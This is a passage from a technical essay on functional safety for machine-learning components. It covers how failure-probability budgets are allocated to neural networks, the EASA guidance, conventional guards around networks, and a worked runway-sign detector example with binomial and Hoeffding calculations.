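Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For α to equal 0.025, the threshold must be 1.96 standard deviations above the average. A higher threshold makes the dangerous mistake rarer, but the device then labels more "right" objects as "left".

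The device has to estimate m and σ from examples, and a small sample may make the estimates inaccurate. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace both with pessimistic values, an average closer to the threshold and a wider spread. Each value still has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough, so the chance that at least one falls short is at most 2γ. Counting every such case as a failure gives the total of α + 2γ. For a sample of 100 left objects, using the pessimistic values moves the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.6 standard deviations above the sample average.

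α is how often the device errs, while γ is a measure of doubt about whether its designers estimated α correctly. Braband and Schäbe note that γ needs a Bayesian reading, in which a probability can express a degree of belief. If the estimates are wrong, they are wrong on every demand and in every copy of the device. The sum of α and γ is a reasonable figure for a single demand, but an operator with a thousand copies cannot count on the γ part of the risk to average out.

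The authors call the example academic because it assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve, which engineers would have to justify in a real application. The assumption matters most at the strictest levels. The authors leave SIL 4, with a total of 10⁻⁴, as an exercise. With the same proportions and the same 100 examples, the threshold would be only about six standard deviations above the sample average, because a bell curve falls away very quickly. A hundred examples provide almost no evidence of how often a real measurement strays that far, so the tiny probability comes almost entirely from the assumed curve rather than the data.

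Braband and Schäbe illustrate how a wrong model can go unnoticed with four sets of points that the statistician Anscombe constructed in 1973. The sets' summary statistics agree to at least two decimal places, yet one set follows a curve instead of a line and another contains a point far from the rest. A neural network that processes images can be wrong in far more ways than a line fitted to points on a graph.

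They end by challenging other researchers to say what checkable assumptions would let anyone make a safety case for a classifier, given only points in two dimensions that belong to two classes and no knowledge of how the points arose. If nobody can, they write, at least some kinds of AI algorithm cannot be used for safety. Until someone does, they see two ways to avoid the difficulty: use AI where its errors cannot cause serious harm, or have a simpler conventional system block its dangerous decisions. They make a good case that a network's errors belong in the calculation, but their example does not show how to obtain a figure for the errors of a real network.

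### From demands to hours

Functions that act continuously need a failure rate per hour, usually written λ, instead of a probability per demand. At a 2019 functional safety event of the German standards body DKE, Putzer proposed a λ_AI for artificial intelligence. Braband and Schäbe describe λ_AI as similar to a hazard rate but without a concise definition.

A formula from Japan shows what such a definition could look like. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, adapt a technical specification for safety sensors, IEC TS 62998-1. They require that the probability P of a safe output satisfy

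P > 1 − L/D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour. The probability of an unsafe output must then be less than L/D. Multiplying that probability by D gives a rate per hour, which could serve as a λ_AI. If the camera and the processor also need part of the budget, L should be the network's share and not the limit for the whole function.

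A SIL 3 function with a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour shows how the choice of demand matters. If a car meets 100 pedestrians an hour, the limit allows the network to dangerously miss one in a billion. If engineers instead count each image as a demand, a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 demands an hour, and the permitted probability of a dangerous miss drops to about 10⁻¹² per image. That would be needlessly strict if the car could miss a pedestrian in one image and still brake after the next. Before using the formula, engineers have to decide how many misses in a row would cause an accident.

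Morikawa and Matsubara apply the formula to a network that measures the distance to an object. For SIL 3 they take a limit of 2.5×10⁻⁸ from the sensor specification, which corresponds to about four demands an hour if L is 10⁻⁷. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the system must remain safe for errors of up to about 5.6 standard deviations in either direction. A standard deviation of 10 centimetres would require a safety margin of about 56 centimetres. As in the sorting example, this assumes that the bell curve holds for errors so rare that few developers would ever observe one.

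In a rough comparison of five safety designs, researchers gave the option of assigning a neural network part of the failure budget a joint-best score for cost and difficulty, mainly because it needs no extra hardware. They acknowledged that engineers had little experience with this approach. They also interpreted the functional safety standards of the time as not allowing a design with an explicit probability of failing a safety requirement.

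### Adding a duty to reduce risk further

Under any of these formulas, developers can meet their target without fixing a known defect, such as the missed umbrellas. Some safety researchers would therefore require developers to show both that the network meets a numerical target, with a stated level of statistical confidence, and that they have made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.

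Suppose a driverless forklift gives way to people unless they wave it through. Its network may detect a wave that nobody made in at most, say, one in 100,000 encounters. Tests on fresh data show that it meets this target, but the developers find that most of the false detections involve people adjusting their hard hats. If a few days of extra data collection and retraining would fix that, the second claim fails until they do the work, even though the network is within its budget.

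The two claims also protect against the opposite problem, in which a team tries everything practicable and its network still makes too many mistakes. Without a fixed target, the team could argue that nobody could have done better. The target keeps the forklift out of service unless it gets a different safety system.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Careful data collection, a thorough search for good training settings and an analysis of the errors support the claim that the developers did what was practicable. They do not show how often the finished network fails. To measure that, developers have to test the network on data that played no part in building it. They cannot offset a poor test result with good development practice, or the reverse.

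This answers the objection in principle, but "reasonably practicable" is hard to apply to a technology that changes quickly. There is no agreed list of measures that reduce a network's errors, and the researchers suggest continuing until further effort brings little improvement. The two claims can also conflict. Retraining the forklift's network means paying for new tests, and a team could cite that cost to argue that the repair was not practicable. A regulator would have to rule out that argument, at least for defects that could kill.

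### EASA's steps from test results to probabilities

The most detailed official method comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, gives provisional guidelines for systems that assist people or work with them under their supervision. When a machine-learning application needs a quantitative safety assessment, EASA expects the application's performance measurements to provide a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure.

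Pai called this position contradictory, since EASA does not ask for such an estimate for conventional software. But the difference has a practical basis, because developers measure a network's errors anyway.

EASA gives a nine-step example of how to get from test results to safety requirements. The figures here are invented and apply to a network that warns pilots of vehicles on a taxiway.

1. The developers describe exactly what goes into the network and what comes out, including any conventional processing before and after it. Here, camera images go in and the positions of vehicles come out.
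2. They list the ways it can fail, such as missing a vehicle or reporting one that isn't there.
3. They choose measurements that capture those failures and set provisional thresholds, for example that the network should miss no more than 1 percent of vehicles.
4. They convert the measurements into a probability for each failure. If the network misses 8 of 1,000 vehicles, the estimate is 0.8 percent.
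5. They work out how much worse the network might do on new data and set a margin, in this case 0.4 percentage points.
6. They recalculate the probability with the margin, which gives 1.2 percent.
7. They examine how the later processing changes that figure. A tracker that combines successive images might find two thirds of the missed vehicles, leaving 0.4 percent.
8. They look for conditions in which errors are unusually common and find remedies. If most misses occur at dusk, they might restrict the system to daylight.
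9. They write the resulting safety requirements.

The margin in step 5 is an average over all inputs, and EASA warns applicants to take this into account. A network that misses 0.4 percent of vehicles on average might miss every yellow one. Step 8 requires developers to study where errors cluster, which here serves much the same purpose as the duty to reduce risk further. They can notice a pattern like this only if the data contains enough yellow vehicles.

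The figure also applies only inside the network's operating domain. EASA expects the system to detect inputs from outside that domain, such as images from a failing camera, and to handle them safely. The agency acknowledges that this is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings.

EASA also separates two sources of uncertainty. Some noise in the data, such as sensor noise or wrong labels, will always remain, and a quantitative assessment has to allow for it. Developers can reduce the other source, a lack of knowledge, by adding data, for example when the training data contained no snow. EASA addresses this second source through learning assurance, a set of requirements for how developers collect data and train and test the network. The two sources are harder to separate in practice, because misses from either count the same in a test. Still, EASA's approach gives the network both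 a numerical failure budget and a required level of rigour, so the safety case doesn't depend on either alone.

In a footnote, EASA calls it "challenging" to relate probability in machine learning to safety analysis and says the matter needs further investigation. It cites *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault, who put probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges. They call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". That can be true of training, which uses sampled data and often random starting weights, but the frozen network that results is deterministic.

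EASA also limits how much can depend on the calculation. Like the draft from SAE and EUROCAE, its paper excludes assurance levels A and B for now. EASA cites limited operational experience and the lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the paper's hardest objectives. Applicants may not avoid the limit by assigning a lower level to an item within the machine-learning component. At level C, the strictest level still allowed, the permitted failure probability is normally about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so a network would not usually have to meet aviation's 10⁻⁹ target.

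The first application in the United States was even less demanding. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. They chose a level D function so that they could learn what evidence is needed to certify a network without putting a flight at much risk.

### European proposals since 2025

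EASA has begun to turn the concept paper's approach into formal rules. On 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA expects the proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety. In comments quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Organisations would have to define an operating domain, test on data that represent that domain, and set measurable performance indicators.

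These points carry over much of the 2024 approach. But a performance indicator is not a failure probability, and EASA's comments to Halldale left open whether applicants would have to convert one into the other. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) did call for a clear link between the evidence for an AI system and the aviation safety assessment, and suggested that authorities ask applicants how they had made that link.

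Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) takes a similar approach in a regulatory notice on AI that could affect an aircraft's airworthiness. Developers must define performance targets for the operating context, as the definition of p requires, and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure.

The European rules are unfinished. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's list of recent work for the September conference included only the first proposal.

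On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the draft adds more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to the draft's opening chapters, EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions. A lower assurance level would reduce the rigour required of the developers, but would not in itself entitle the network to a larger share of the failure budget.

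## The case for putting the budget on the equipment around the network

Engineers can also try to depend on the network as little as possible. If a simpler device can stop the network's dangerous actions, the safety case can rest mainly on that device, which engineers already know how to assess. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue for this approach in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They worry that the effort to make AI itself safe will lead engineers to use it badly.

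They point out that people usually want AI for reasons other than safety. A car maker might use a network for adaptive cruise control because it gives a smoother ride than simpler methods. If the network misjudges a distance, a separate collision-avoidance function can still stop the car. Making the network itself safe could also make it less useful. Developers would have to choose a type of AI they can analyse, restrict what it learns, or reject every output that breaks a fixed rule, even if that output is better than a conventional program's.

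Winther and Fredriksen think even the car's safety functions could do without AI. Radar or lidar (laser ranging) with simple rules could prevent collisions, and a car could stay in its lane by following a cable buried in the road. The cable would suit a factory or a bus lane better than a whole country's roads. Their other examples are established practice. Nuclear power plants have separate systems that shut down the reactor, and railway signals change to "stop" when the equipment detects certain faults.

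The conventional guard that Braband and Schäbe suggest must be simple, check all the dangerous decisions and have the full safety integrity level that the hazard requires. Their other option, giving the AI no critical role, could cover assistance systems. They write that such a system normally needs no integrity level if a human can always override it. This condition is hard to meet because the person also has to notice the error in time.

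### Detecting danger and switching in time

Suppose a network steers a driverless cart around a warehouse. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a small conventional computer, the guard, can disconnect the network and apply the brakes. The guard does not have to recognise a person. It works in three steps:

1. Many times a second, it compares the distance ahead with the distance the cart needs to stop.
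2. If the gap is too small, it disconnects the network.
3. It applies the brakes, which bring the cart to rest before it hits anything.

The guard has to begin early enough. A cart moving at speed v, with a delay t for detection and switching and a braking deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 2.4 metres to stop. A scanner that reliably detects a person at 3 metres leaves some margin. At 2.5 metres per second, the cart needs about 3.6 metres, so the same guard acts too late even if every part of it works.

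This guard monitors the state of the cart and does not check the network's commands. Winther and Fredriksen note that such a design gives the AI the most freedom, because the guard intervenes only at the last moment. The design suits systems that change slowly. A guard can instead check each command before it takes effect, but its designers then need rules for which commands are acceptable.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, covers both designs. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report requires particular care with moving systems, because momentum can carry a machine into danger after the back-up has taken over. Engineers can use control barrier functions to calculate the latest safe moment to switch to the back-up. These functions define a set of states from which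 a controller can keep the system safe, even under the worst inputs the designers have allowed for.

Winther and Fredriksen apply these ideas to existing plants. If a plant already has an independent safety function, engineers can install AI beside the old controller and add a monitor that selects one of them in each control cycle. The monitor returns control to the old controller before the AI's behaviour triggers the safety function. Bad decisions by the AI might stop the plant too often, which is a reliability problem, but the safety function still protects people. The developers must show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function. The AI could continue to learn in service because this argument doesn't depend on its inner workings.

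Some plants have no separate safety function, so the monitor and the old controller have to provide the safety themselves. Winther and Fredriksen would then require evidence that:

- the monitor detects when the system leaves its set bounds and switches before it becomes unsafe;
- the old controller can avoid an unsafe state from the position in which it takes over;
- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

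They consider this workable in many cases, depending on how quickly the process can change. The cart travelling at 2.5 metres per second would not meet the first requirement.

### The network's error rate becomes a demand rate

Suppose the cart's network steers dangerously towards somebody once in 100 hours, and the guard fails to stop the cart on 1 such occasion in 10,000. If the guard is no more likely to fail when the network errs than at other times, the accident rate is

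10⁻² per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Without the guard, the network would have to reach 10⁻⁶ dangerous errors per hour, or one in 114 years of continuous driving. Ten carts would need more than eleven years to drive a million hours. A rate of one error in 100 hours is far easier to measure. In trials with dummies in place of people, ten carts would make about 50 dangerous errors in three weeks, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30 percent.

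The network's error rate therefore still matters in the calculation, because it determines how often the guard has to act. If a software update makes the network err once in 10 hours, the accident rate rises to 10⁻⁵ per hour even though the guard is unchanged. A company that needs 10⁻⁷ can make either the network or the guard ten times better. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes this choice in general terms, with developers setting a network's accuracy target by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling its errors elsewhere in the design.

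Operators can also check the network's failure rate in service by having the guard record every intervention. TR 5469 accepts incident statistics from an approved system as continuing evidence of safety. Where developers cannot prove that the AI's core functions are correct, it suggests deriving acceptable failure rates for those functions from the goals for the whole system, which amounts to giving them a failure budget.

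Multiplying the network's error rate by the guard's figure of 1 in 10,000 fits blind spots in the scanner better than broken parts. One error in 100 hours means about 88 demands a year, which makes the guard a high-demand function, so engineers would specify its hardware by dangerous failures per hour. A broken scanner also causes at most one accident if somebody finds and repairs it afterwards, but if the scanner cannot detect objects below its beam, the cart can hit one after another.

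It also fails if the same conditions affect both the network and the guard. Suppose half of the network's dangerous errors happen in dusty air, where the guard misses 1 demand in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The accident rate is then

10⁻² × (0.5 × 10⁻² + 0.5 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 5×10⁻⁵ per hour

This is about fifty times the original result. The guard's average performance may therefore be misleading, so engineers have to test the guard in the situations where the network tends to go wrong.

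### How ISO/IEC classifies guarded networks

TR 5469 classifies AI both by how engineers use it and by the three technology classes, which describe how far existing safety methods apply.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
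| B1 | Used only during development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, where the resulting function cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of separation and control of the AI's behaviour |

For AI of any class at level D, engineers can use the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards. At all other levels, class II needs additional requirements, and when the report appeared, no known set of methods would make class III safe enough. A guard is therefore most valuable for class III networks, if it can bring them down to level D. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in operation.

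A guard does not guarantee level D, though. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the cart's network does whenever it makes a dangerous error. By that example, a class III network could not drive the cart, even with an excellent guard. The same problem applies to Winther and Fredriksen's continually learning controller. They could answer that their monitor controls its behaviour as level D requires, but they would need to show that the monitor keeps the demand rate from rising. The classification is only an example, so it leaves room for this argument.

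A hydrogen system for ships shows how uncertain the boundary is. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes AI that estimates the size of a leak during refuelling and forecasts where the gas will spread. Operators can use the forecast to act before the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4 percent in air. At that limit, an independent conventional system automatically shuts down refuelling, whatever the AI predicts.

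Flehmig and colleagues assign their AI to level D. But operators use its forecasts to avoid costly shutdowns, so it changes how often the shutdown system has to act, which suggests level C. In their design, the AI and the shutdown system can also take readings from the same sensors. If a sensor reads too low, both could miss a leak, even if they run on separate computers.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to the technical report, is meant to turn this material into requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. The series also covers AI that helps to design and check safety functions. BSI describes it as the work of a joint group from the international committees on AI and functional safety. DIN lists the first part as a document for use alongside existing functional safety standards.

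The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is unfinished. Comments on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October 2026.

### A guarded robot arm

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built a set of guards for the Japanese company Hitachi, following the designs in TR 5469. The institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes the project, which ran from August 2024 to March 2025. A simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered its space in various ways. The arm's AI had learned to plan its movements by trial and error, which does not guarantee safe output.

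The engineers listed the ways the AI could go wrong and added protective measures that operate while the robot is running. They tested the result in 10,000 simulated scenarios, recording how often the robot finished safely and how often it completed its task. Each measure improved safety, and together they worked better than any one alone, which suggests that they deal with different risks.

The guards also intervened in some scenarios that the AI could have completed safely without them, but Fraunhofer IKS judged the loss of productivity acceptable. The results support the general design but do not supply a figure for a fault tree. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had required a guard that fails once in 10,000 demands, the engineers would have expected only one failure.

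### Where a guard is hard to build

The warehouse guard works because detecting that something is too close is much simpler than recognising a person. Some other tasks have no simpler substitute, since a laser scanner cannot tell whether a traffic light is red or whether a sign marks a runway. A device that checked the network's answer would have to read the light or the sign itself, which is the task the designers wanted the network for. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller may not handle image data reliably. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, for instance in autonomous driving, and that designers who need it for a safety function may be unable to assure it.

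*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor called FAME that would detect when a car's AI fails without warning and then trigger a safe state. The monitor would count as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, so the safety claim would not rest entirely on the complex AI. This resembles the standard's D + QM split. But the developers still need evidence that the monitor detects enough failures. For perception, that evidence may be as hard to obtain as evidence about the network itself.

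Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by using another source of information. An aircraft's position on an airport map can show that it is approaching a runway, even if no one has read the sign, and a traffic light could transmit its colour by radio. A second network could check the first, but the two might make the same mistakes.

The car can also behave more cautiously when its perception is uncertain. The National Academies give the example of a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and approach until it can recognise the object, and at night it could turn up its headlights. This reduces the harm from uncertain answers but does little about confident mistakes. It also requires the network to estimate its own uncertainty well, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs make errors too. Part of the safety claim therefore still depends on learned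 components.

A guard also needs something safe to switch to. The cart can stop, but an airliner in flight cannot, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. In such systems, the fallback has to keep control for a while. Winther and Fredriksen cite a 2021 standard practice from ASTM, an American standards organisation, for keeping the behaviour of aircraft functions within safe bounds during flight when the functions are too complex to assure in advance. A simple autopilot that can hold the aircraft level may be enough while the crew takes over. But if only the network can do the task, switching it off leaves the system uncontrolled.

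Needless interventions can cause accidents as well as delays. Suppose a car's guard brakes hard for no reason once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a serious rear-end collision. These collisions would occur 10⁻⁶ times an hour, as often as the accidents that the cart's guard fails to prevent. TR 5469 also warns that if the limits are too tight, the AI behaves like the limiter and the benefit of using the AI disappears.

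Engineers can reduce the danger by having the guard slow the car before it brakes hard, or by handing control to an older controller first, as Winther and Fredriksen propose. They can also loosen the limits, but the guard then has less time to act when the danger is real. To find the best setting, they have to include both missed dangers and needless stops in the fault tree and add up the accidents each causes.

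## A worked allocation for a runway-sign detector

In the 2025 paper, Pai traces a failure budget from a whole aircraft system down to a single neural network, which to Pai's knowledge nobody had done systematically before. The system warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Pai takes the example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), keeping the size of its budget but correcting its fault tree and statistics.

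### From the alert to the missed sign

A camera films the ground ahead of the aircraft, and the network checks each image for a no-entry sign. A conventional program confirms the sign if the network detects one in at least six of 12 successive images. A controller then sends a warning to the cockpit. The controller can also brake the aircraft, but Pai's calculation covers only the warning.

The 2024 study rated the loss or malfunction of the warning as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because pilots remain responsible for watching for signs and the warning is there in case something distracts them. That rating is debatable. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) assigned a similar network level D if it only showed pilots the signs it found, level C if it triggered cockpit warnings or automatic braking in hazardous situations, and level A or B if it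 guided an aircraft that taxied by itself. Pai's system would be at level C on that scale, and the usual target for that level is 10⁻⁵.

In Pai's fault tree, the warning malfunctions if it sounds without a sign or stays silent when there is one. The 2024 study had treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. Pai objects that a system can be switched on, in working order and available but still fail to warn. Possible causes of a malfunction include faults in the cockpit warning system, the controller and other hardware. As usual, Pai leaves out errors in conventional software, but assigns a probability to the network's errors.

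The example budgets 4×10⁻⁴ failures per flight for missed signs, a tenth of the whole system's target of 4×10⁻³ for an average four-hour flight. The aircraft meets two no-entry signs on an average flight, so the budget per sign is 2×10⁻⁴, or two missed signs in 10,000.

Pai calls this last figure both "per flight" and "per taxi operation". It makes sense only as a probability per sign, because the division by two has already accounted for the number of signs. If it were a limit per flight, the limit for each sign would be only 10⁻⁴. Pai's final requirement for the network would satisfy that limit too.

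### From the sign to the image

The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, it covers about 15.4 metres a second. It travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the system first sees the sign from 85 metres away, about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, remain for detecting it. Taking twelve images in that time requires roughly ten a second.

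The system misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. Suppose the network misses it in any one image with probability p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of missing the sign is then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the missed ones. There are 792 ways to choose seven images out of 12, for example, so at p = 0.1 the probability of exactly seven misses is

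792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7×10⁻⁵

Adding the cases with 8 to 12 misses brings the total to about 5×10⁻⁵, or one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the budget. The total would reach the budget at a p of about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten.

A network rarely has to meet a safety target with a single answer, so its own requirement can be surprisingly lenient. The National Academies contrast a network's 97 percent accuracy with a safety target of 99.9999999 percent, and conclude that the design of the system has to make up the difference. Here, combining 12 images raises the success rate from 90 percent to 99.995 percent, at least in theory.

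The designers could also change the number of detections they require. The formula allows a miss rate of about 0.083 if the system needs seven detections and about 0.172 if it needs five. (Pai reads a slightly higher range, from 0.087 to 0.177, off a graph.) Requiring fewer detections lets the designers use a worse network, but a few mistaken detections can then more easily set off a false alarm.

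Dmitriev and colleagues chose five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution, which suits counts of rare events with no fixed maximum. Misses in 12 images can't exceed 12, so the binomial formula above fits them better. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 study that the binomial would be more precise. Putting their two figures into the binomial formula gives about 4×10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter, twice the budget. Both calculations also treat the misses as independent, which can produce a far larger error than the choice of distribution.

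### The number of test images

Pai bases the required number of test images on the gap between the two figures already derived. The network's miss rate must be no more than 0.1 on the test images, and its true miss rate must stay below 0.124.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far a measured rate is likely to stray from the true one. For η independent images, the probability δ that the two differ by more than ε satisfies

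δ ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

To keep that probability below a chosen δ, the developers therefore need

η ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. With these values, the test needs 26,393 images. If the network passes, the developers can take its true miss rate to be no more than 0.112. At that rate, if misses are independent, it would miss about one sign in 9,500, or roughly half the budget.

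The inequality holds for any distribution of the data, which makes it pessimistic. Pai mentions that the normal approximation could allow smaller samples, and by that method about 7,000 images would be enough. With either method, halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of images needed.

Pai suggests applying the same formula to training data, which is harder to justify. The formula assumes that the developers fixed the network before they saw the sample, but training selects a network because it fits the sample. A valid bound must account for every other network that training could have selected. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that such bounds remain too loose for large networks. EASA's draft Issue 03 separates the bound that developers derive in advance from their check of the finished network, and Pai's figure is useful for that check.

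The images also have to be independent. Filming 2,200 approaches and taking 12 images from each would yield about 26,400 images, but far fewer independent ones. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tried to show that wrong detections by networks that detect cars with lidar stayed below a given limit. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit of evidence, neither of their two public driving datasets was large enough to show this for any of their target limits.

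An aviation test set can contain many images but little evidence about new flights. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) describe a network that finds the runway during a landing. They reserved 3,488 real images for the final test and used no landing for both training and testing, so the network wasn't tested on near copies of its training images. But the test images came from only nine flights, so they contain much less evidence about new flights than 3,488 images from separate flights would.

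### When misses come together

The 12 images of a sign are even more alike than images from different parts of a flight. The camera takes them within about 1.2 seconds, in the same light, while the aircraft moves 19 metres. If low sun washes out the first image, it will probably wash out the twelfth.

Successive images don't always share an error. *Failing to Learn* (2017), a study of perception in self-driving cars, reports that detectors often find an object in one image and lose it in the next, even when little has moved. Whether an error persists depends on its cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for automated driving, treats errors due to rain or snow as independent from one image to the next, because the falling drops or flakes keep changing. An oncoming car with an awkwardly reflective surface, however, will cause the same problem in every image. On an airfield,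 faded paint on a sign would also cause a repeated error.

The table shows how much this can matter. In every row the network misses 10 percent of all images, the rate Pai's requirement allows, and the rows differ only in how the misses are spread among the signs. The two middle rows use invented figures and assume that one sign in ten is hard to see, perhaps because of low sun, and that misses are otherwise independent.

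| How the misses are spread | Signs missed | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with independent misses | 0.005% | One quarter |
| 30% of images for one sign in ten, 7.8% for the others | 0.39% | 19 times |
| 50% of images for one sign in ten, 5.6% for the others | 3.9% | 190 times |
| Every image for one sign in ten, none for the others | 10% | 500 times |

The last row is an extreme case, but the second is ordinary. A network that does about four times worse in low sun than in other light would exceed the budget by a factor of 19, even though its average score is the same as that of a network that meets the budget.

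Even a very small group of difficult signs can use up the budget. Suppose the network behaves as the formula assumes for almost every sign, but misses a few signs in all 12 images, for example because snow covers part of the lettering. The ordinary signs use 0.5×10⁻⁴ of the 2×10⁻⁴ budget, so the difficult ones can make up no more than 1.5 signs in 10,000.

A test of single images would not reveal the difficult signs. They would raise the network's miss rate from 0.1 to about 0.10014, an increase far smaller than the 0.012 tolerance of Pai's test. In 26,393 images of different signs, the developers could expect about four difficult signs among more than 2,600 ordinary misses.

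The formula also gives strange results for stricter targets. If the warning counted as a major function, with a budget a hundred times smaller, the network's permitted miss rate would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.06. A budget scaled to aviation's catastrophic target of 10⁻⁹ would still permit a miss rate of 1.6 percent. An engineer who assumed the misses were independent could then use a network that fails on one image in 60 for a function whose failure would destroy the aircraft. Such a network would very likely meet a sign it cannot recognise.

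Research on road vehicles also suggests that the grouping of misses matters more than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that its detector sometimes missed. The length of the gaps in detection affected the collision rate much more than the overall share of missed images did, and the car could avoid a crash despite frequent misses if each gap was short.

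*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses an example in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred 10 percent of the time, the probability of 14 in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴, and the crash would be practically impossible. But the misses may not be independent, because a single unfamiliar paint scheme on the stopped vehicle could cause all 14.

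### Testing whole encounters

Pai accepts that successive images are correlated and so do not meet the binomial formula's conditions, but replies that the formula is used only to write the requirements. When the developers verify the finished system, they must use realistic, correlated image sequences and may not assume independence.

Pai adds that random misses fall between two extremes, a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. The requirements derived from random misses are then supposed to be the minimum for the network, and any systematic behaviour that meets them would also meet the budget.

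This defence works for Pai's full list of ten requirements, because the first limits missed signs to fewer than 2 in 10,000. A network that misses one sign in ten completely would fail that requirement but could still pass the image-level requirement, which allows it to miss 10 percent of images. The two extremes do not help here, because the image-level requirement excludes a network that is always wrong but allows many networks that miss 10 percent of images and do worse than random misses would.

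The image-level requirement can also rule out a network that would be safe. A network that misses exactly every third image has a miss rate of 33 percent, far above the limit, but it detects the sign in eight of every 12 images, which is enough for the system to confirm every sign.

A score on single images is still useful during development because it is easy to measure and quickly shows whether a new version has improved. But the safety claim has to rest on the share of signs missed. To measure that share, developers must test the network and the confirmation program together on separate encounters with signs, and proving a rate as low as two in 10,000 takes a great many encounters.

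Another of Pai's requirements does not reliably catch misses that occur together. It sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 18.7 percent for a sequence of 12 images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two missed images. A network that behaved exactly as the formula assumes would exceed this limit for about one sign in nine. The ratio can therefore be used to flag sequences for closer inspection, but not as a strict limit on each one.

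Developers could also keep a separate miss rate for each set of conditions, as in the two-city example. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure probability with independent trials is rarely adequate for learned components. Their method makes estimates for situations such as rain at night and measures how uncertain each estimate is. This would reveal the hard-to-see signs in the table, or at least show that the developers had too few images of them.

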